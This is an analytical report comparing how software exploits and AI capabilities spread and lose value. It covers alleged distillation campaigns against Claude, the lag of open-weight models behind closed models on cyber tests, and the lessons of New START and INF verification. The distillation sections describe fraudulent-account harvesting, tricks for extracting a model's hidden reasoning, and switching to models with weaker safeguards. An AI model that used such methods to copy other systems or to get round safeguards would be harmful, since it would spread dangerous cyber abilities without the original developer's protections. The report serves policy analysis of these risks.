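Anthropic now argues that looking for flaws one at a time scales poorly, and that developers should also close off code that outsiders don't need to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes such a change in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. After Anthropic reported its findings, OpenSSH's developers released a version in which about 20% of the code was no longer reachable before a user logs in. Any secret exploit that relied on reaching that code without logging in would have stopped working, even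 if neither Anthropic nor the developers had found the flaw it used.

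## Distillation campaigns and why AI capabilities spread instead of expiring

A state without a leading AI model can still benefit from someone else's, because developers can train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

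Anthropic could close the accounts, but it couldn't take back the answers or undo any training that used them. AI abilities therefore tend to spread once exposed, whereas an exposed exploit loses targets over time because a software company that learns of it can usually repair the flaw.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its own model, the student, to match a rival's model, the teacher, at finding missing checks in programs like Ledgerbox. It goes through four steps:

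1. Choose the prompts. The company collects thousands of programs, some with a missing check, and writes a request to find and repair the fault in each.
2. Collect the teacher's answers. It sends the requests to the rival's model and saves the replies, with the reasoning that led to them if it can get it.
3. Filter the answers. It drops refusals, duplicates and repairs that don't work when it runs the program.
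4. Train the student. The student predicts each saved answer one word at a time, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the teacher's next word more likely.

A single request of this kind looks harmless. Anthropic says that volume reveals distillers, for example when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Distillers also use the teacher model to grade answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude do this with a marking scheme. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

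In step 4, a number called the loss measures how far the student is from the teacher. If the company can see the teacher's probability for every possible next word, the loss at each word is

L = −Σ q(w) ln p(w)

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, p(w) is the student's, and Σ adds up all the possible words. If the company has only the teacher's text, the loss is

L = −ln p(w*)

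where w* is the word the teacher wrote. Training lowers the average loss over all the words in all the answers.

Suppose an answer so far reads "The printing feature never asks for a", and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| password | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| login | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| code | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With full probabilities, the student's loss is 0.93, and it can reach the minimum of 0.80 only by matching the teacher exactly. With text alone, the student sees one word, such as "password", and its loss is 0.69. It can reduce this loss to zero by always answering "password", but it would then be too certain, because the teacher would choose another word three times in ten. If the teacher answered 1,000 times, the three words would appear about 700, 200 and 100 times, and the average loss would again be about 0.93. The student can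 therefore learn the same probabilities from text, but it needs many more answers.

The older version of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, uses a model's full probabilities. Outsiders can't use it on a model like Claude, because its maker doesn't show them the probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert therefore prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, which he says almost every developer does. Fortune (2026) framed the dispute as a question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

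### The accusations and the evidence

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days before Anthropic. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to hide it, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

In September Anthropic published much larger figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

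| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
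| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. These exchanges may not all have become training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their models' work. It says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of this traffic.

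Anthropic links accounts to companies through IP addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. It says the campaigns justify those limits.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. The Chinese government has called such claims groundless. In September it threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the claims to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model.

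The US government has sided with the American companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo of 23 April by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios promised that the government would share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. The Lawfare writers doubted that this would worry Chinese developers.

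In July Kratsios claimed more specifically that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) ever released. The Insider's Russian-language report, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, describes the public evidence. A screenshot showed K3 calling itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research found that K3 did so in a notable share of its responses. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers said there was no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

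A model that calls itself Claude has probably seen text written by Claude, but that doesn't show how its maker got the text or how much it helped. If Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, as Anthropic later claimed, some of the responses in which K3 called itself Claude may have come from Claude. Researchers could rule this out by testing a downloaded copy of K3, but Moonshot wasn't due to release the weights until 27 July, after the screenshot spread.

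The government's fullest statement is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies, says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also repeats the claim about K3 and Fable, which Anthropic's own report doesn't support. That report says only one distillation case involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and Zhipu is the only company it describes as targeting Fable.

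Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. These problems make the advisory weak evidence about what any model learned from another, but they don't disprove the campaigns, which several companies reported separately.

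### What a copy gains and what it lacks

The main evidence against distillation used to be that students copied a teacher's style more than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The students picked up ChatGPT's style, and people who compared the outputs rated them as competitive with it. But they got more facts wrong than ChatGPT, and tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training answers hardly covered.

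Two results from early 2025 showed that reasoning is easier to copy. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model R1. One solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning instead. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on just 1,000 worked answers from Gemini, which raised its score from 8 of the competition's 30 problems to 15. The starting models were much stronger than those of 2023 and probably already knew most of the mathematics, so the worked answers mainly had to teach them to use it.

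Anthropic's September report says that, in the company's own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. Its explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. If that is right, a state could get better at finding exploits for its arsenal by copying answers about ordinary programming. But the report gives no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

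Kratsios says that distilled copies don't reproduce the full abilities of the American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is uneven. It can help a lot with a skill for which a company has no training method of its own, but the teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and nobody can reliably predict when.

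Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the February campaigns. That is about 7 to 20 times the comparable training data for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, and enough to make a meaningful difference. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. That judgement now needs revising, because DeepSeek's July campaign averaged more than five times that number every day, and the *s1* result suggests that a small set of well-chosen answers can be enough to teach a narrow skill.

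A larger disagreement concerns reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that it needs the student's own attempts, which no teacher can supply, so a company that wants a leading model still needs chips and expertise. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Fox News that distillation lets a company extract abilities that the teacher gained through reinforcement learning (Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). He called the gains from distillation "meaningful" and "substantial", but admitted that Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely. Both can be right, because a copier can skip part of the work needed to match the teacher but has to do its own training to go much further.

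Safeguards mostly don't carry over to the student model. Some are separate programs that check requests before or after the original model sees them, so the model's answers don't show how those programs work. The model's own refusals could teach a student to refuse, but a distiller has little reason to ask forbidden questions and would discard any refusals in step 3. The new developer can add its own safeguards, but if it releases the weights, users can remove them with further training.

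Safeguards can still make a model harder to copy, but the copier can turn to another strong model with weaker protection. To make its next model, GLM 5.3, better at cyber tasks, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of flaws into practice exercises. They first tried to collect solutions from Fable, but gave up because Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, they then switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker.

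### Outputs, published methods and weights

Distillation is one of three main ways AI capabilities spread to new holders, and the original developer has less control over the other two.

| What the newcomer gets | What it still needs | What the original developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | A fairly strong model to train, and chips for the training | Close accounts and hide the reasoning, which limits further copying |
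| A published method | Data, chips, skilled staff and time | Nothing |
| The weights | Enough chips to run the model | Nothing, except where the thief or downloader depends on its services |

OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, when it announced the model in September 2024. The following January, DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a method that worked, and other developers could then use it without collecting answers from anyone else's model. Lambert says Chinese companies' published research shows they are very good at this kind of training. If so, they would keep that ability even if every American company cut off their access.

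Someone who obtains the weights gets the whole model at once, including any weakness in its safeguards. A developer may release the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, or a thief may copy them. Either way, running the model requires substantial hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A government could provide that much memory, but a home computer has far less. Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new users for a time because it ran short of computing power.

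The routes also combine when a company distils a restricted model into an open-weight one, because everyone who downloads the result gets some of the restricted model's ability without querying that model. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for treating distillation as a security problem.

### What exposure does to an exploit and to an AI ability

As EternalBlue showed, exploits can spread as easily as AI abilities, or more easily, since a copied exploit needs no training. But exploits, unlike AI abilities, lose targets as computers are patched. Every computer that received Microsoft's patch was one fewer target for EternalBlue.

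Defenders can't patch an AI method the way they can patch a software flaw. Suppose a researcher publishes a way to train models that makes them twice as good at finding missing password checks. Ledgerbox's programmers can use the method to find their own mistakes, but they can't stop it from working for others, because it depends on mathematics and ordinary computers rather than on a mistake in somebody's product. After publication, more people can use the method, and targets disappear only as defenders repair them one by one.

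Owners keep an exploit secret so that it will continue to work, but they keep an AI method secret so that others won't have it. If the method leaks, its owner loses only the lead it gave them.

The contrast is weaker for a model that runs on its maker's own computers, because the maker can withdraw access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that, on early evidence, new measures cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. The company now restricts what new accounts can do with Claude's hidden reasoning and closes networks of linked accounts, in some cases within two hours. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French report, notes that Anthropic made the measurement itself and that distillers may have moved to other providers. It also reports that Anthropic turned down payment for trillions of tokens.

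Even a 99% cut may leave a distiller with a lot of material. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measures the cut in extracted reasoning text, not exchanges, and the text distillers still get may be less useful. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Lawfare (2026) argues that the US government has too little leverage over China to stop this trade.

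Withholding a model altogether seems to work better. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. But Lambert expects companies to keep selling access to most of their leading models, because that is how they make their money.

The tricks that distillers use to get at hidden reasoning are much more like exploits. In one case, Anthropic says, a company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then ran a larger campaign with the few that had worked. Anthropic can block a trick after detecting it, just as Microsoft can patch a flaw, but the student model retains anything the distiller has already taught it.

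Copied models also fall behind newer ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, presumably because the older one was no longer the best model to copy. A copy keeps its abilities, but its usefulness for finding software flaws also depends on what other people's models can do. Suppose a copied model can find 100 flaws in a program, and defenders with a newer model find and fix 90 of them. The copy then has only ten left to find. How soon this happens depends on how far the copy lags behind the newest models and how fast maintainers can release patches.

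An AI model's usefulness in an attack also depends on flaws that people can fix. A state that distills a rival's exploit-writing model can produce exploits faster, but it doesn't get the exploits the rival has stored. The copy's exploits are as perishable as any others, but for a given shelf life, producing them faster gives the state a larger arsenal. Patching individual flaws would not shrink the arsenal to its earlier size unless patches came faster or there were fewer flaws to exploit.

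Declarations of exploits and of AI abilities therefore go out of date in different ways. After a year, some of the exploits on a list will no longer work. A list of states with a given AI ability will probably still be right about every state on it, but it may omit others that have since acquired the ability, including some that copied it without the original holder's knowledge.

Inspection also carries different risks for exploits and AI models. A state that shows inspectors an exploit may lose it, because they can report the flaw to the software's maker. If inspectors question its AI model instead, the state keeps the model, but they could use the answers to train another one. Worked solutions to 1,000 problems would give them as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used.

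## How long an AI lead lasts compared with an exploit

Whoever builds the strongest AI model has an advantage only until others catch up, by copying or through their own research. Most recent estimates put this at months. The best open-weight models match a leading closed model, which people can use only through its maker's service, about four to seven months after the closed model's release. By comparison, half of the secret exploits in RAND's data lasted more than five years.

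Exploits have therefore lasted many times longer than AI leads, though most writers call exploits perishable. But these figures measure different losses. A model that falls behind can still do everything it did before, whereas an exploit stops working on a computer once the owner installs the patch.

### Britain's test of open-weight models

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, gives results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

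One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the eight hardest require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other kind was a long attack on a simulated network. In the main example, a model has to complete 32 steps to get through a company's network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours.

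| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Simulated network | None given; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Over 7 months |

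AISI's overall figure of four to seven months doesn't cover the last row. The figure fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, better than open-weight models in general. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders.

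For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It warns against applying its results to non-cyber abilities, or assuming that open-weight models will match the recent jump in ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026.

The second warning matters because this method can only measure leads that have ended. When AISI published, Mythos Preview had led the open-weight models for about three months and was still ahead. Leaving out unfinished leads can make the typical lead look shorter than it is.

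Later tests suggest that the jump was hard to match. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and it couldn't complete the hardest levels of a test that involved writing exploits for Chrome. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the next Zhipu model. Barry used a different measure from AISI's, so comparing their results doesn't show whether the gap grew between July and October.

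### General ability and time at the top

Barry's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, also measures AI models' general ability, using an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one from January to May 2026, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

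The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open-weight model only had to come out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

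A rough check also gives a lag longer than four months. The average gap was eight points, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the leaders gain eight points in just under seven months, so four months is at the low end of what Epoch's data support.

When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR. If that still holds, the eight-point gap means the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models can.

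Individual models lose first place much sooner. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Some of these lead changes fall within the margin of error, and counting only the clear ones would make several leads moderately longer.

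The seven-week figure measures how long a single model leads, not how long a company or country does. Epoch AI restarts the count even when a company overtakes its own model, as OpenAI did when it released o1 after o1-mini had led for 96 days. The United States has led for years, although no single model has led for a full year. According to Epoch AI, every model to take the lead since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

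The lag between countries is the most relevant of these figures for an agreement between states. But it is based on models that people outside the companies could test, and a government may have access to better ones.

### Losing an advantage and losing an effect

The median exploit in RAND's data lasted about five years. That is roughly nine to 15 times the lag of four to seven months, and 38 times the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. About four in five of the exploits lasted at least a year, longer than any of the average lags above.

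Exploits probably don't last as long as they used to. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. But even if AI has cut the mean life of an exploit from 6.9 years to one, half would still last more than eight months, assuming a constant risk of expiry.

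The usual contrast between perishable exploits and lasting AI abilities holds for what a capability can do, but not for the advantage it gives its holder over rivals.

| | What ends the advantage | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Someone else finds, steals or publishes it | The target is patched, changed or replaced |
| AI model | A rival gets a model that is as good | The holder loses access to the model, or nothing is left for it to do |

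RAND's figures measure how long a flaw stays publicly unknown. That doesn't exactly match either column of the table, but it is closer to an advantage than to an effect. If we treat it as an advantage, a typical exploit kept its holder ahead for years, while a typical leading model did so for months.

One likely reason is that rivals know what to aim for. When a company releases a leading model, it publishes the test results, so competitors can see what is possible and try to match it. A state with a secret exploit gives its rivals no such information.

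An overtaken model can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October, two weeks after Barry's finding, in which researchers gave Firefox security fixes to GLM-5.3, a model more than half a year behind the best closed models. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Each exploit needed one click from the victim and cost about $1,000.

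A state therefore needs a model at least as good as its rivals' if it is looking for flaws that nobody else has found. An AI lead matters less for breaking into neglected routers through old flaws, because that takes only a model that is good enough, and many others can have the same one.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

AI leads may last longer than the benchmarks suggest. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. A model tuned this way appears to catch up before it really has. AISI's results point the same way, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attacks than on the short tasks.

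Some of the strongest models are also missing from the index. Epoch scores only models with enough public results, and companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Its table lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. A company that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it has a lead three months longer than the release dates show. But followers can hold models back too, so this doesn't always make the measured gap too small.

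The lead may also be growing because Chinese developers are short of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes new American limits on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases as a result. It suggests that these limits and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. That figure is a forecast, and the article weakens its case by presenting Epoch's cyber lag as a gap in general intelligence.

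Other estimates are shorter. In September, Mozilla put the lag at four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). In December, Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, but Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

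AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models' ability slightly, because it didn't adjust its set-up for them. These models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. On tasks the cheaper model can sometimes complete, the extra attempts may matter more than a few months' difference in ability.

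Some of the disagreement arises because gaps can be measured in time or in points. On another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. Suppose the leading model scored 47 in September and its successor scored 65 in November. An open-weight model that reaches 47 in December is three months behind by date, but it is 18 points behind the current leader and may need much more than three months to close that gap.

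It's unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch's general measure widened slightly. Even the longest of these recent estimates, nine months, is half the 18 months by which a quarter of the exploits in RAND's study had died, so the comparison with exploits holds whichever estimate is right.

### What a declaration loses

A declared list of exploits becomes inaccurate one item at a time. At RAND's rate, a list of 25 has about a 39% chance of losing at least one exploit in seven weeks, and the rest would still be correct.

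Since early 2024 the leading AI model has changed about seven times a year, so a yearly ranking would miss most of the changes. If two states declared which model was best on the day it took the lead, there would be about an even chance that they were wrong seven weeks later. A ranking of countries would have put the United States first throughout that period, but it wouldn't have shown whether China was four or 14 months behind.

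Rankings are also harder to correct than lists of exploits. A state can update its list by testing its own stock, but to update its rank it has to know what other states' models can do. The order can also change when the models themselves haven't changed. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, and a recent change to Artificial Analysis's method moved Chinese models slightly further behind.

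States could avoid this problem by declaring what a model can do instead of where it ranks. For example, a state could declare how many of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack its model completes. A rival's progress wouldn't make that number wrong. But the number would only be a minimum, and it could become too low even if nobody changed the model's weights, because people often find ways to get better results from a model after its release.

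## New START and the limits of periodic declarations

A declaration that goes out of date can still be useful if the parties correct it often enough. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, worked this way from 2011 until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Each government sent the other an updated list of its long-range missiles and bombers twice a year and reported changes in between.

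New START's timetable would work poorly for exploits. If exploits last as long as the ones RAND studied, about 7% of those on a list would stop working before the next list was due, and if they last a year on average, 39% would. Notices between lists kept the missile count up to date, but a state that tells its rival about a new exploit is likely to lose the use of it.

### How New START kept the count honest

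New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not in service. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains the last limit as a guard against "break out", in which a state keeps many spare launchers and then quickly brings them into use.

Warheads are small and easy to hide, so the negotiators tied the count to the missiles and bombers that carry them. Inspectors could check how many warheads were on a particular missile. Each bomber counted as one warhead, so that part of the count changed only as the bomber fleet did, over years. The number of weapons on the bombers could change much faster. The United States has up to 800 weapons available for its bombers and could load hundreds of them within days or weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

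Several measures supported the count:

1. Declarations. Each side reported its numbers within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes. The figures went into a database that the parties updated every six months.
2. Identifiers. Every long-range missile and heavy bomber had its own number.
3. Notifications. Each side told the other when a weapon moved or changed status.
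4. Inspections. Each side could make 18 visits a year, ten of them to sites with deployed weapons.
5. Satellites. Each side could watch from space, and the other had promised not to interfere.

These measures worked because each one could be checked against the others. Suppose Russia reports that missile 4071 has left its base for repairs. American inspectors arrive at the base at short notice and read the numbers on the missiles there. If they find 4071, or a missile whose number isn't in the database, they have evidence of a false report. They can't visit every base, but Russia doesn't know which one they will choose.

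### What the United States could see after the reports stopped

Russia began blocking American inspections in 2022. After suspending the treaty in February 2023, it also stopped sending data updates, notifications and missile-test measurements, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The United States then withheld its own. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but American inspectors could no longer check whether it did.

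With no Russian declaration for almost two years, American officials had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. They concluded that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but they couldn't say for certain whether it was complying. They thought it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it at times.

Under New START, the United States and Russia could track each other's arsenals well because missiles and submarines are large and take time to build. Without updates, a quarter of a list of exploits would be out of date after two years at the rate RAND found, and satellites could not show which exploits had expired.

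In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. The United States had not answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists warns that planners on both sides will now rely more on worst-case assumptions. It considers on-site inspections implausible in the near future. One of its authors has helped design an alternative in which states monitor each other's launchers and bombers by satellite.

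### The inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, had already gone further than periodic lists and visits. From mid-1988 each side could station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one missile plant on the other's territory, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the programme. The Americans chose Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets went to Magna in Utah.

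The inspectors monitored their assigned plant around the clock to confirm that it wasn't assembling banned missiles. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the Soviet team checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors could also patrol the perimeter, and at Votkinsk they pulled missile rail cars through a scanner.

Arms Control Wonk (2009) explains that monitoring production gives some confidence that the other side isn't building missiles designed to be hard to find. A declaration shows what a state holds on one day. Inspectors at the factory gate would also see a missile that left in February and disappeared before the July declaration. But they could watch only the plant they had chosen, so they would miss a secret factory elsewhere.

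An exploit can leave a building over a network or in somebody's pocket, so inspectors could not track exploits by watching a gate. They would have to read everything an intelligence agency sends out, and no agency would agree to that.

### What a six-monthly list of exploits would miss

If the death rate is constant and exploits last m years on average, a list of exploits loses a fraction 1 − e^(−t/m) of its entries in t years. At the RAND rate, it loses 7% in six months.

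The list also omits any exploits the state has acquired since it was drawn up. If the number of working exploits stays the same, the list omits as many working exploits as it includes dead ones. Some exploits that the state acquires after one list stop working before the next, so they never appear on any list. The table applies this to a state that always holds 100 working exploits, just before its next list is due.

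| Mean life | Dead exploits still on the list | Working exploits missing from it | Exploits that came and went unlisted | Reporting interval that keeps 90% of the list working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 7 | 7 | Fewer than 1 | Almost 9 months |
| 1 year | 39 | 39 | 11 | 38 days |
| 3 months | 86 | 86 | 114 | 9 days |

At the RAND rate, New START's timetable would be good enough for most purposes. If exploits lasted three months on average, the parties would have to report every nine days to get the same accuracy, and more than half of the exploits a state acquired would never appear on a six-monthly list. Without a current estimate of the mean life, the parties couldn't tell in advance which case applied to them.

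These are the errors on the last day before an update. Averaged over the six months, the dead share is about 3.5% in the first row, 21% in the second and 57% in the third.

The declared total of 100 is correct in every row, but a state could still exceed a cap between reports. It could acquire extra exploits just after one report, use them, and disclose the surplus flaws to the software's makers just before the next.

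### Why states can't report changes to their exploits

New START's parties notified each other of changes. A missile works just as well after the other side learns its number and location. But if a state announces that it has an exploit for the missing password check in Ledgerbox, its rival can fix its own copies, tell Ledgerbox's maker or write the same exploit.

The state could leave out the details and report only that it had gained one exploit, but then its rival could not check the report. Reporting a loss can reveal too much even without details. If a state reports losing an exploit the day after Apple patches a serious flaw, its rival can guess which flaw it was and search old records for break-ins that used it.

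Waiting until an exploit is dead before naming it would be safer, but the list would be incomplete for the exploit's whole useful life.

New START's other measures don't transfer well to exploits either. A missile can't be in two places at once, so its unique identifier helps inspectors catch a false report. An exploit can have any number of identical copies, and a label on one reveals nothing about the rest. If inspectors examine the exploit itself, they learn the flaw it uses.

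Nuclear researchers have worked on an easier version of this problem, because states also don't want to reveal where every warhead is. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a warhead moves or changes status, its owner sends the other side a sealed digital record that the owner can't alter. Each record is linked to the previous one, and a mathematical proof shows that the change obeyed the treaty's rules without revealing what the change was. The other side can later ask the owner to open selected records. The system could handle several updates a day, so it would replace periodic lists with a nearly continuous history.

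A state can still enter false information in a sealed record. Perry and Zhukov expect the underlying databases to be honest partly because a state that loses track of a warhead risks theft or unauthorised use, and partly because satellites might expose a discrepancy. Neither reason applies to exploits. An agency can keep an unrecorded copy without losing anything, and nobody outside will see it. Opening a record about an exploit would also reveal the flaw it uses, so ExTRUST, the subject of the next section, compares stockpiles without opening them.

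States today publish much less detail than this. The best overview is *Cyber Arms Watch*, an index by Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. It compares what 60 states say about their offensive cyber capabilities with what outsiders believe about them. It puts cyber arms control at roughly the stage nuclear arms control had reached in the 1950s, because states don't agree on what a "cyber weapon" or a "cyber force" is.

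General statements at least go out of date slowly. A government's statement that it has a military unit for cyberattacks will probably still be true in five years, but a rival learns almost nothing from it about which systems the unit could break into next month.

### What states could declare about AI

Notification works better for AI models than for exploits, because rivals can't patch a model after a company reports finishing it. The report does reveal how far the company has progressed, but leading companies publish most of that information anyway when they release a model.

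A state could declare at least four things about its AI industry, and they change at very different speeds.

| What the state declares | How fast it changes | What others could watch between declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Over months and years, as companies buy chips and build data centres | Chip deliveries, construction and power use |
| Training runs | A run can start and finish within months | Power use, and records kept by the chips |
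| Models | A leading company may finish a new one every month or two | Notices from the company, checked by people inside it |
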